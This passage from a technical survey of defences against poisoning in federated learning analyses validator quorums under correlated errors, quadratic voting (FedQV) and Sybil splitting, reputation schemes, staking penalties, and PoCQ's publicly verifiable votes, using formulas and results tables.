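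A beta-binomial model can show how much this matters. Each update gets its own error probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and all honest validators share it. Some updates are therefore hard for everyone and others easy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formulas for choosing a distribution with average error $p$ and correlation $c$ between any two voters' errors:

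$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-c)}{c}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{c}$$

Applying this model to the 20 validators, with 11 votes needed and the same average error rates as before, gives the following results.

| Correlation between honest errors | 4 liars: poison accepted | 4 liars: honest update rejected | 9 liars: poison accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
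| 0.3 | 3.5% | 10.1% | 12.1% |

With four liars, a correlation of only 0.1 between errors makes a poisoned update over a thousand times more likely to pass. The change is much smaller with nine liars, because two mistakes were already enough. The exact figures depend on the model, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that voters with the same accuracy and pairwise correlation can still produce very different majority results. But the figure of six in a million is not reliable without evidence that errors are independent.

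### What extra validators cannot fix

More validators help to average out individual mistakes, but not shared ones. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

At an error correlation of 0.1, 16 honest validators are worth about six independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about ten. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models used as judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them worth only 2.2 independent voters. Federated clients may be more or less alike than these models, so a designer has to measure the correlation for the actual system.

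In the extreme case, a backdoor has no side effects that the validators' test can detect, so every validator votes yes and raising the quorum does not help. Li and Hai show that when voters' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote. The remedy is a different test, or several tests that fail for different reasons.

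Adding validators also cannot help when most clients are malicious. If 11 of 20 clients are malicious, a random committee of five has a 60% chance of a malicious majority, and a committee of all 20 is certain to have one.

### Setting the quorum from pilot data

A pilot can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. Li and Hai did this for committees drawn from 28 AI models, using half of the test cases to choose the quorum and the other half to check it. Taking the costs of the two errors into account reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlated errors reduced it by another 3 percentage points. The balance could be different in federated learning, but the same procedure applies:

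1. Simulate clients with realistically uneven data, and create honest updates and poisoned ones from every attack of concern. Include attackers who know the validators' test. Record how each honest validator votes on each update, at several stages of training.
2. Calculate the error rates separately for each attack and each type of honest client. An average could hide an attack that nearly always passes or a group of clients that the validators nearly always reject.
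3. Set the largest number of malicious clients that the defence must withstand. If the server will use committees, draw them from the simulated population many times so that the number of liars varies as it would in practice.
4. For each recorded update, replace the malicious validators' votes with lies and keep the honest votes as they were cast. Counting these ballots preserves any correlation between honest mistakes, so there is no need to assume independence or fit a model.
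5. Calculate both errors for every possible quorum and choose the one with the lowest expected cost, subject to a maximum false rejection rate for each type of client.
6. Check the chosen quorum on updates from separate training runs, including at least one attack that played no part in choosing it.

The pilot has to be large enough to support the claimed error rate. If none of 300 independent poisoned updates passes, the true pass rate for such updates could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Updates from the same training run are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. If no quorum keeps both the acceptance of poisoned updates and the rejection of honest ones acceptably low, the designer needs a better test, more varied validators or a stricter limit on who can join.

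## Turning vote counts into weights and a record

After a vote, the server can exclude an update that misses the quorum, weight each update according to its votes, or add the result to the client's reputation for use in later rounds. Suppose one update gets 12 yes votes out of 20 and another gets 10. With a quorum of 11, the server applies the first in full and discards the second. If it uses the share of yes votes as a weight instead, the updates get weights of 0.6 and 0.5. A difference of a few votes near the quorum then matters less, but any poisoned update with at least one yes vote has some effect. A reputation combines evidence from many rounds, but it also lets mistaken votes affect later rounds.

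### Weighting an update or excluding it

In October 2026, Shrestha and Joshi compared weighting with exclusion in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*. Their server calculates continuous scores itself instead of collecting votes, but it must then choose between the same two options as a server with a vote count.

The server applies each update alone to the global model and measures the change in accuracy, $a_k$, on 1,000 labelled images, about ten times as many as FLTrust needed. It then compares this change with the others in the round:

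$$z_k = \frac{a_k - \operatorname{median}(a)}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}\lvert a - \operatorname{median}(a)\rvert}$$

This comparison flags only updates that do much worse than the rest, which spares many useful updates from clients with unusual data. A quality score measures how closely an update's direction matches the coordinate median and whether the update is unusually long. The trust score combines both measures with the client's past results and recent participation.

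Shrestha and Joshi trained a model to read handwritten digits with 50 clients, with ten taking part in each round. Ten of the 50 were malicious and changed every label to the next digit. One version of the defence only weighted updates by trust, while another also excluded any update with $z_k$ below −3.5 or a quality score below 0.55. The table shows results for moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet α of 0.5), then for very uneven data (α of 0.1).

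| Method | Accuracy | False rejection rate | Missed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% / 79.6% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Weighting by the current round's score | 98.4% / 96.5% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Weighting by the trust score | 98.4% / 96.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Trust weighting with exclusion | 98.4% / 95.3% | 9.7% / 23.1% | 4.2% / 11.5% |

Weighting admitted every poisoned update but protected accuracy at least as well as exclusion. With moderately uneven data, honest clients finished with trust scores of about 0.48 and attackers with about 0.03. In a round with eight honest clients and two attackers, those scores would give the attackers 1.5% of the weight. On the very uneven data, accuracy was about one percentage point lower with exclusion, although that version also used a trimmed mean, which may explain part of the difference. Using past results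 made almost no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the attackers poisoned every round they joined.

These results cover only label flipping, which does not produce the huge updates of a scaling attack. A client with 1% of the weight can still move the model by the length of a normal update by sending an update 100 times as long, so weighting also needs a limit on update size. Exclusion is also useful because, as Shrestha and Joshi point out, an accepted update may earn its sender credit or payment.

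### Weights that follow the data

Weighting by dataset size can undo the protection of a robust rule. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this on skin images from six medical centres, one of which held 53.4% of the training data. When the server weighted the median by dataset size, that centre alone determined the result. An attack by that centre lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points under rules that depended on these weights, but the attack itself lowered it by only 2 to 4 points under rules that counted each centre equally.

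In *FEDQV*, Chu and Laoutaris (2024) use quadratic voting to try to reduce the influence of large datasets. In ordinary quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting $v$ votes costs $v^2$ credits. Two votes cost four credits and three cost nine, so each additional vote costs more than the last.

In FedQV, a client's ballot is the cosine similarity between its newly trained model and the previous global model. The client calculates this itself and sends it with its model and dataset size. The server rescales the similarities in each round so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\bar{s}_k$ is the rescaled score, the client receives

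$$c_k = \begin{cases} 1 - \ln \bar{s}_k & \text{if } \theta < \bar{s}_k < 1-\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\min(n_k c_k,\ B_k)}$$

Here $n_k$ is the dataset size, $B_k$ is the client's remaining budget and $v_k$ is its weight in the global model. The server then subtracts $v_k^2$ from $B_k$. In the main experiments, $\theta$ was 0.2 and each budget started at 30. Chu and Laoutaris call this a masked voting rule because clients do not see their budgets or how many votes they cast.

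A client outside the accepted range gets no votes and loses $1 - \ln \bar{s}_k$ from its budget. The rescaling always puts at least two clients outside the range, so with ten clients per round, the false rejection rate is at least 20% when everyone is honest. Taken literally, the formula also wipes out the budget of the client with the lowest similarity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone implementing FedQV would need to change this. They would also need to measure dataset size in relative units, because otherwise a client with 600 examples would spend its whole budget in one round.

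### Is FedQV truthful?

Chu and Laoutaris prove that FedQV is truthful in the game-theory sense, meaning that honest voting is a client's best strategy whatever the others do. The proof defines a client's payoff as its gain from the vote minus the credits it spends. That definition fits attackers poorly, because they want to damage the model and may not care about leftover credits.

The formula can also reward a false ballot. A client whose true score rescales to 0.7 would get 27% more votes by reporting a similarity that rescales to 0.3. The main deterrent is that the client does not know the other scores, so a false report might fall outside the accepted range and lose it credits. Attackers who can estimate those scores face less risk. Honest reporting therefore depends more on secrecy and penalties than the theorem implies.

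### Splitting one client into several

Chu and Laoutaris illustrate the square root with three clients whose datasets have sizes 1, 1 and 2. The third client is malicious. Under plain averaging it holds half of the weight. If all three get the same credits per unit of data, quadratic voting reduces its share to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{1+1+\sqrt{2}} = 41.4\%$$

The attacker can undo this by registering as two clients of size 1. Each client gets one vote, which restores the attacker's share to 50%. Splitting into more clients raises that share above the attacker's share of the data.

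| Identities sharing the same data | Attacker's votes | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 41.4% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 58.6% |
| 8 | 4.00 | 66.7% |

Chu and Laoutaris report that the full method does better than the square root alone and gives the three clients weights of 1, 1 and 0, but the published rule cannot produce those weights in a single round. With three clients, rescaling gives one a score of 0 and another a score of 1, so at most one client can vote.

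The weakness is well known in quadratic voting. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, study it in organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Splitting tokens equally among $n$ accounts multiplies the owner's votes by $\sqrt{n}$. They point out that the theory behind quadratic voting assumes one verified identity per voter, and prove that a fixed fee per account does not restore the intended limit on large holders. Even with verified identities, according to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), separate voters who collude gain in the same way as one voter with several accounts. In federated learning, an attacker who controls many real phones would have this advantage.

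Chu and Laoutaris do not discuss Sybil identities, but FedQV gives each new identity a fresh budget, so each client must keep only one. Dhasade and colleagues also note that FedQV assumes stable identities. A server using it therefore needs a separate way to control registration.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes checking hospitals' identities before they can participate. Its experiments show that similarity tests are not enough, because Sybils that added independent noise to their updates looked less alike than the honest hospitals, while FoolsGold relies on Sybils looking more alike. Robust aggregation rules withstood a minority of Sybils in the main test but failed when Sybils made up 50% or 60% of participants.

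### FedQV's results

Chu and Laoutaris trained models with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and sampled ten clients per round. The data were mildly non-IID (Dirichlet α = 0.9). Each pair below lists accuracy under plain averaging first and under FedQV second.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 98.8% → 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 66.9% → 67.4% |
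| Gaussian noise | 9.7% → 10.5% | 10.0% → 27.4% | 15.3% → 19.8% |
| Fang, aimed at Krum | 10.6% → 98.0% | 10.0% → 79.4% | 10.0% → 53.3% |
| Min-Max | 35.0% → 85.3% | 10.0% → 67.3% | 10.0% → 19.1% |
| Attack designed for FedQV | 71.4% → 56.9% | 35.9% → 62.1% | 10.0% → 11.1% |

FedQV did far better than plain averaging against the Fang attack, but it barely helped against Gaussian noise on digits or Min-Max on CIFAR-10. In the attack designed for FedQV, malicious clients changed both their models and their similarity scores. Results under this attack varied widely between runs, especially on digits.

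The gains against Fang and Min-Max are hard to explain. In those tests, the attackers calculated their similarity scores from clean updates and then sent poisoned ones, so the ballots contained no information about the poison. A server could prevent this by calculating the similarities itself, but it would then have to see individual models.

Backdoor results were also mixed. A simple backdoor's success rate on digits fell from 68% to 0.2%, but a scaling attack still worked about 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor designed to last through later training worked slightly more often under FedQV (57%) than under plain averaging (52%).

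Chu and Laoutaris then gave clients with good reputations larger budgets. When half the clients were malicious, this improved results against Gaussian noise and scaling by at least 26% compared with equal budgets. FedQV can therefore benefit from a record of past behaviour, provided attackers cannot manipulate it.

### How a reputation changes

A simple reputation is a running average of acceptances and rejections. With the parameters from *PoCQ*, a client starts at 0.5 and its reputation changes each time the server judges one of its updates:

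$$R_{t+1} = 0.9R_t + \begin{cases} +0.1 & \text{if the server accepts the update} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it rejects the update} \end{cases}$$

The server keeps the result between 0 and 1. Three rejections in a row lower the client's reputation to 0.35, then 0.215, then 0.0935. If the server excludes clients below 0.1, the third rejection excludes this one. A client that has built its reputation up to 1 falls below the cut-off on its sixth consecutive rejection.

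How quickly this works depends on how often each client takes part. If the server draws 60 of 3,400 clients per round, each client takes part about once every 57 rounds, or three times in about 170 rounds. A reputation is therefore more useful among a few organisations that train together repeatedly than among thousands of phones.

### Attackers who stay above the cut-off

If the server rejects a share $q$ of a client's updates, the reputation settles around an average $m$ that satisfies

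$$m = 0.9m + 0.1(1-2q), \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1-2q$$

The average stays above 0.1 if the server rejects fewer than about 45% of the updates. An attacker can also time its attacks to keep its reputation above the cut-off. If it repeats a five-round cycle of attack, honest update, attack, honest update, honest update, its reputation never falls below about 0.116, even if the server rejects every poisoned update. It can therefore attack in 40% of its rounds indefinitely.

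An honest client with the same rejection rate may do worse because it cannot choose when rejections happen. Its average reputation would be 0.2, and one rejection at that level would lower it to 0.08.

A patient attacker does direct damage only through the poisoned updates that the server misses, and these also improve the attacker's reputation. The table shows the approximate limit for an attacker who wants to keep an average above 0.1, assuming that the server accepts all its honest updates.

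| Share of poisoned updates that the server catches | Attacks per 100 turns | Poisoned updates that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 75% | 60 | 15 |
| 50% | 90 | 45 |

If the server catches fewer than 45% of an attacker's poisoned updates, the attacker can poison every round without being excluded. Reputation is therefore least useful against informed attacks that usually pass the vote. Raising the cut-off would exclude attackers that are caught less often, but it would also exclude more honest clients.

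Attackers can also abandon a bad record. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes malicious clients that disconnect and return with new strategies. If they can return under new names, a starting reputation of 0.5 lets them escape earlier penalties. *FLARE* (2025), a reputation scheme, covers clients that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour, but rules out this problem by assuming that clients cannot forge identities.

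Starting newcomers at zero makes a new identity less valuable. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) reports that newcomers could earn good reputations, but only slowly. One client that switched from malicious to honest behaviour at round 100 did not reach the average reputation of good clients until about round 360. Honest newcomers face a similar delay. Reputations also fall slowly, which gives an attacker time to exploit a good record. A client that turned malicious at round 100 did not fall to the average for bad clients until about round 260.

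### Making credit slower than blame

Another remedy is to make a good reputation slower to earn than to lose. RECESS, described in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does this without voting. The server sends each client a rescaled and slightly altered copy of its last update, presented as the combined update, and measures how the client responds. Honest clients should keep moving towards what fits their own data, even if those data are unusual, while attackers who calculate their updates from other clients' updates should change direction more sharply.

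Each client starts with a trust score of 1, which the server lowers in proportion to how abnormal the client's response is. The server raises the score only after a period of good behaviour, such as ten passed tests in a row. An attacker who fails at least one test in every ten can therefore only lose trust, and the server excludes it when its score reaches zero. This would defeat the five-round attack cycle if the tests detected the attacks.

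Exclusion is important in RECESS because a client's weight falls slowly as its trust score drops. The server weights a client with trust score $T$ in proportion to $e^T$, so a client with a score just above zero still gets 37% as much weight as one with a score of 1.

Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to recognise the tests and behaves honestly during them. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST under the Fang attack when the attacker knows the honest updates.

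| Detection frequency | No attack | Constant attack | Attack that avoids tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 82.4% | 21.8% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 82.3% | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| 50 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 100 | 82.2% | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| 200 | 82.2% | 81.1% | 80.1% |

The paper concludes that the evasive attack has little effect, but this holds only with frequent testing. A testing frequency of 10 was enough against the constant attack, but the evasive attack still cut the model's accuracy by more than half. More frequent testing slows training because the server pauses training for each test.

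Yan and colleagues also argue that intermittent attacks matter little because later honest training repairs the damage, but this may not be true of backdoors. In their tests, a scaling attack's backdoor worked every time against standard RECESS, and the server stopped it only by replacing the weighted average with a median. They also argue that real clients often take part just once, so an attacker who behaves well first may get no later chance to attack, but the server then has no record by which to judge these clients.

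*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses different rates for penalties and recovery. If a round damages the model, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in it by a number below 1. After a good round, it multiplies by a number slightly above 1, up to a maximum reputation of 1. Clients with higher reputations are more likely to be chosen again. For example, with rates of 0.8 and 1.05, it takes five good rounds to undo one bad round, and a client's reputation declines if more than about 18% of its rounds are bad.

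This scheme also penalises honest clients for sharing a round with an attacker. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server initially draws ten at random for each round, an honest client will share about 63% of its rounds with at least one attacker. The attackers' reputations should eventually fall below those of honest clients, because attackers are present in every round they spoil, but honest clients could lose a lot of influence first.

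### Lasting penalties for honest clients

An occasional false rejection means the model misses one update, but a reputation score can turn repeated false rejections into a client's exclusion. This is most likely to affect clients with rare or minority data, which existing methods often undervalue or exclude, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025).

An average false rejection rate can hide this harm. Shrestha and Joshi found a rate of 23% on very uneven data, but did not establish which honest clients the server rejected. If the server rejected 23% of each honest client's updates, the simple reputation formula would give them all an average reputation of about 0.54. The overall rate would be the same if the server rejected half of the updates from 46% of honest clients and none from the rest. The first group's average reputation would be near zero, and the server would eventually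 exclude almost half of the honest clients.

Malkani found that robust rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, so dataset size does not reliably predict which hospital will be discounted. For heart disease, it was the smallest hospital, but for breast cancer and skin images, the rules tended to discount larger institutions. Wrongly excluding a large hospital can make the model much less accurate. Training without the largest one lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points on heart disease and by 8 to 10 points on skin images.

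Shrestha and Joshi suggest putting suspicious clients on probation instead of using one permanent threshold. The server could reduce such a client's weight, keep testing its updates and let its reputation recover.

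## Catching voters who lie

A quorum limits the damage lying validators can do, and a reputation can reduce their influence over time, but neither shows which votes were lies. A vote against an honest client may come from a liar or from an honest validator with unusual data. CrowdGuard's stacked clustering and FLShield's filter look for ballots or reports that differ from the rest, which works only while most validators are honest and broadly agree. Other designs penalise voters on the losing side, or require voters to publish evidence that anyone can check.

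### Bad-mouthing, vouching and copying

Bad-mouthing means voting against honest clients to exclude them. It can do harm even if nobody sends a poisoned update, because the global model loses the excluded clients' data. If there are also poisoners, each honest client's exclusion gives them a larger share of the weight.

Vouching is the opposite lie, a vote for an accomplice's poisoned update. It is harder to spot because the liar can vote truthfully on everyone else, so most of its ballot will match the honest ones.

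A validator can also skip the test and copy someone else's vote. It usually does this to save computing time or collect a payment, not to damage the model, but a copied vote adds no evidence. Ten matching votes may come from only two or three real tests. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a blockchain-based design for adapting large pretrained models, treats copying as one of the main threats from validators, along with false results and failure to reply.

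Clients can copy updates as well as votes. In free-riding, a client pretends to train to receive the finished model without contributing any data. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes the simplest method, sending the global model back unchanged. A server can easily detect this, so a more careful free-rider adds random noise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes another method, in which the free-rider submits the difference between two earlier global models as its own update.

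*FedBlock* (2024) reports an experiment in which between 10% and 30% of the validators in a backdoor defence submitted random or reversed scores. The defence got worse when anyone could validate, but not when only clients with a trust score above one half could do so. That restriction works if the clients that lie are also the ones that send bad updates. An attacker could get around it by training honestly with some of its clients and using them only to cast false votes.

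### Why a recorded vote is not a verifiable one

Several designs store signed votes on a blockchain. The signature proves who cast a vote, and the blockchain makes the vote hard to alter. Neither proves that the voter ran the test or reported the result truthfully.

VBFL, which Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, is an example. In each round, the system randomly assigns devices to train, validate or record the results. A validator trains the global model for one pass through its own data. It then measures the accuracy of its own model and of the client's model on its private test data:

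$$d = A(\text{validator's own model}) - A(\text{client's model})$$

The validator votes against the client if $d$ is above a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was 8 percentage points, so a validator whose own model scored 90% would reject a model that scored 80%. Nobody else can check either score without the validator's data. Validators may also choose their own thresholds, so even someone with the data could not prove that a vote was dishonest.

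The payments do not encourage honesty either. VBFL pays validators the same amount for each vote, right or wrong, so a validator could vote at random and still collect the full reward.

Chen and colleagues tested VBFL with 20 devices, three of them malicious. The malicious devices added noise to their models when training and reversed their votes when validating. The reversed votes made almost no difference to accuracy, but this was an easy test. With five validators per round, the malicious devices had a majority in about 0.9% of rounds. Every validator also used the same test images, and the training data were IID, so honest validators had little reason to disagree.

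LBFL has a similar problem. According to *PoCQ*, a committee retrains each update for one pass and combines the result with the dataset size and number of training passes reported by the client that submitted it. Other clients cannot check the private result or the submitting client's claims.

Non-IID data make lies even harder to identify. In *PoCQ*'s experiments with no malicious clients, the false rejection rate was 10% for VBFL and 81% for LBFL. When honest validators reject honest clients this often, a vote against an honest client is poor evidence that the validator lied.

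### Making the losing side pay

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, try to deter voters from lying without proving that they lied. In each round, some randomly chosen clients train the model, and others test the combined model on their private data. Each tester votes to accept the model if its score is at least 95% of the previous round's score, and the majority decides.

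Every voter must stake tokens. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes, and the winning side shares them. For example, if ten voters stake 8 tokens each and the vote is 7 to 3, the three losers forfeit a total of 24 tokens and each winner gains about 3.4. Clients that trained also forfeit a stake if voters reject the combined model. The system permanently removes any client that runs out of tokens.

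Dong and colleagues argue that a rational client will never lie under these rules. Let $r$ be the share of voters who lie and $\gamma$ the stake. If $r$ is below one half, each liar loses $\gamma$. If it is above one half, the liars win and divide the honest voters' stakes, so each gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. The average over all values of $r$ is

$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

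A liar therefore loses about 31% of its stake per vote on average. But the integral treats every value of $r$ as equally likely, so a 90% share of liars is as likely as a 10% share. This conflicts with the paper's assumption that fewer than half of all clients are malicious.

It makes more sense to fix the number of liars and calculate how often they would win the vote. Suppose the system draws five voters from 20 clients, every liar votes for the wrong side, and honest voters never make mistakes.

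| Liars among 20 clients | Average return to a liar, per vote |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.84 stakes |
| 8 | −0.26 stakes |
| 9 | −0.12 stakes |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.17 stakes |

This supports the conclusion about rational liars as long as they are a minority of all clients. They sometimes win a round by luck, but lose more than they gain. Once they are a majority, lying is profitable, because the scheme rewards agreement with the majority whether or not it is honest. Honest clients then lose tokens until the system removes them.

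### Attackers who are willing to pay

The argument also assumes that attackers care mainly about tokens. A business rival might value damage to the model far more. Leaving winnings aside, lying is worthwhile for a group with a 5% chance of changing the result if they value the damage at more than 19 times their combined stakes.

Larger stakes increase the penalty for lying. Clients in the experiments started with 64 tokens, so they could lose 32 votes at a stake of 2 tokens but only two at a stake of 32. Larger stakes also hurt honest clients, because every client that trained in a round loses its stake when voters reject the combined model. Dong and colleagues found that when many clients were malicious, larger stakes could shorten the time honest clients stayed in the system.

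Honest voters also lose tokens when unusual data lead them to disagree with the majority. A client with rare data may do better by guessing how others will vote than by reporting its own result. If voters can see earlier votes before casting their own, they can easily earn tokens by copying the leading side.

In the main tests, 50 clients trained a model to predict loan defaults. With 40% of them malicious, accuracy was 70.9% under plain averaging and 95.5% with staking, compared with 97.5% when nobody attacked. Staking also helped on non-IID chest X-rays. The malicious clients in these tests sent poisoned updates but voted honestly, because Dong and colleagues took their theorem to mean that nobody would lie.

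The experiments tested lying voters with only honest clients doing the training, and the liars ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. This setup does not show what happens when malicious voters protect poisoned updates. It also does not cover a lying majority, since 45 of the 50 clients voted in each round and at most 20 were malicious.

### Publishing the evidence behind a vote

PoCQ takes a different approach, in which validators do not use private test data at all. They judge only the size and direction of an update, so others can repeat the calculation. There is no central server, and every client both trains and validates. One round works as follows:

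1. **Commit.** Each client trains and publishes a hash of its update, a short code that changes if anyone alters the update. It also publishes the norm of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. For the model in the experiments, this meant four norms for about 1.66 million parameters.
2. **Assign validators.** The hash of the previous block on the blockchain determines which four to six validators will judge each client. Anyone can work out the assignments, and no client can choose its own validators.
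3. **Reveal.** Once all the hashes are on the blockchain, each client sends its full update to its validators, who check it against the published hash and norms. An attacker therefore cannot wait to see the honest updates before choosing its own.
4. **Test the size.** The validator compares the client's norms with the median norms of the other updates it holds, including its own. It flags a matrix if the client's norm is more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it, and rejects the update if at least two of the four matrices are flagged.
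5. **Test the direction.** The validator calculates the cosine similarity between the client's update and the coordinate median of the others. It rejects the update if the similarity is below −0.1. This allows an update that is merely unrelated to the others, which is common with non-IID data.
6. **Publish the vote.** The validator signs and publishes its vote with the ratios and similarity behind it.
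7. **Recompute.** Anyone can recalculate the ratios from the published norms and assignments, and check whether the vote follows from the published evidence.
8. **Challenge.** A rejected client can challenge a vote against it. The validator must then disclose the updates it used, so that others can recalculate the similarity.
9. **Count and penalise.** The system discards votes from clients caught breaking the rules and permanently removes those clients. It counts the remaining votes in proportion to reputation, and an update needs more than half of the weighted vote.

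Suppose the median norms are 2.0, 1.0, 4.0 and 0.5, and a client's norms are 3.0, 2.8, 11.0 and 0.6. The ratios are 1.5, 2.8, 2.75 and 1.2. Two are above 2.5, so an honest validator must vote against the update. If the client's second norm had been 2.0, only one matrix would be flagged and the update would pass the size test. A validator that then rejected it on size alone would contradict the public record.

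The system permanently removes a client only when there is proof of misconduct. An honest client with unusual data can fail the size or direction test, so rejection only lowers a client's reputation. If its reputation falls too far, the system suspends it for five rounds, and later suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds.

### Lies that only a challenge can expose

The direction test is necessary because reversing every sign in an update leaves all its norms unchanged. For the same reason, the published norms can't be used to check a reported similarity. A bad-mouther can therefore vote against an honest client and publish a false similarity of, say, −0.5 to match the vote. Nobody could detect the lie without seeing the updates.

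A challenge can expose this lie, and a validator that refuses to answer loses automatically. But a challenge also exposes the updates in the validator's comparison group, which puts other clients' privacy at risk. The system discourages pointless challenges by reducing a client's reputation if its challenge fails.

Vouching is a more serious gap. A client can challenge only the votes on its own update, and only if that update was rejected. If validators approve an accomplice's sign-flipped update and publish false similarities, no honest client can challenge their votes. The protocol could close this gap by letting other clients challenge acceptances or by auditing some acceptances at random, although both would expose more updates.

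Reputation does not solve the problem either, because it depends only on whether the system accepts a client's own updates. A client that trains honestly and lies when voting can keep a high reputation unless someone proves that it lied.

### Results against poisoned updates

The experiments used PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images in nine classes. Twenty clients trained for 50 rounds on moderately non-IID data (a Dirichlet α of 0.5), and four of them sent poisoned updates. Each pair of percentages below is the false rejection rate followed by the missed attack rate.

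| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 / 7.0 | 4.9 / 48.9 | 77.3 / 8.2 |
| Sign flipping | 0 / 9.0 | 7.8 / 31.4 | 79.1 / 7.7 |
| Fang | 4.6 / 92.5 | 10.1 / 100 | 75.8 / 100 |
| "A little is enough" (LIE) | 0.1 / 100 | 7.8 / 100 | 72.6 / 92.3 |
| Min-Max | 0.7 / 95.0 | 7.8 / 75.0 | 77.8 / 3.6 |

Precision is the share of excluded updates that were poisoned. Averaged across the five attacks, it was 0.581 for PoCQ, 0.391 for VBFL and 0.181 for LBFL. Excluding updates at random would give about 0.20, since a fifth of the clients were malicious. PoCQ's advantage comes largely from rejecting few honest updates. It caught most of the noisy and sign-flipped updates but missed more than 90% of the poisoned updates in each of the three informed attacks.

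It caught no LIE updates. Their average similarity to the comparison group was 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so by this measure the poisoned updates looked more normal than the honest ones. Checking the votes does not help here, because honest validators also accept the poisoned updates.

The missed attacks did little harm in this test. Plain averaging reached 77.6% accuracy without an attack and lost less than 3 percentage points under every attack except sign flipping, which reduced it to 67.9%. PoCQ raised accuracy under sign flipping to 77.2%. The results therefore show useful protection against sign flipping, but they provide little evidence about informed attacks strong enough to damage the model.

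The comparison with VBFL may understate how well VBFL detects attacks and overstate how long it takes. *PoCQ* describes VBFL's validators as retraining each update they receive, which could partly repair a poisoned model before the test. The overview by Chen and colleagues gives the same impression, but in their detailed algorithm, a validator retrains only its own model and tests the client's model as it is.

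PoCQ's validation took 125 milliseconds per client per round, about half as long as LBFL's. Checking the extra signatures took up most of the time saved, so the full protocol took 296 milliseconds, compared with 308 for LBFL. The protocol added about 8% to the length of a training round.

### Results against liars and free-riders

The researchers then tested clients that cast false votes or copied updates. Accuracy without any attack was 77.6%.

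| Behaviour | Malicious clients | Removed or suspended | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-mouthing | 3 | 3 | 76.7% |
| Bad-mouthing | 6 | 6 | 76.8% |
| Bad-mouthing | 9 | 9 | 75.8% |
| Bad-mouthing with the Fang attack | 6 bad-mouthers, 4 poisoners | 6 bad-mouthers | 67.7% |
| Resending an old update | 4 | 4 | 77.2% |
| Copying another client's update | 4 | 4 | 77.7% |
| Resending an old update with small changes | 4 | 2 | 74.9% |
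| Copying another client's update with small changes | 4 | 0 | 77.2% |

PoCQ removed every bad-mouther, even when they made up 45% of the clients, and it removed no honest clients in those three tests. It can do this more reliably than counting votes alone because the proof does not depend on how many other validators are honest.

However, the liars were easy to catch because they rejected every client assigned to them, whatever the evidence. The system identified all of them by comparing their votes with the published values. No liar in the tests vouched for an accomplice or published false similarities to support a false vote. The tests therefore show that public recalculation works, but not whether challenges can catch a careful liar.

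Removing liars can leave the system more exposed to poisoning, as happened in the combined attack. PoCQ removed the six bad-mouthers but none of the four Fang attackers, and it suspended four honest clients. The Fang attackers' share of active clients rose from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. A designer should therefore check whether the defence can still handle the remaining poisoners after removing the liars.

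Exact copies of other clients' updates are easy to detect because identical updates have identical hashes, but changing a copy slightly gives it a new hash and gets it past this check. The altered copies had almost no effect on accuracy, probably because they stayed close to honest updates. The harm is mainly unfairness, since the free-rider gets the model without contributing.

The rule against copying may also allow an attacker to frame an honest client. The attacker could intercept the client's hash and try to get it onto the blockchain first, making the client look like the copier. The attacker would also lose its own place, because it could not produce the matching update, but it might accept that. Adding the sender's identity to the hash would prevent this attack.

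### Where PoCQ breaks down

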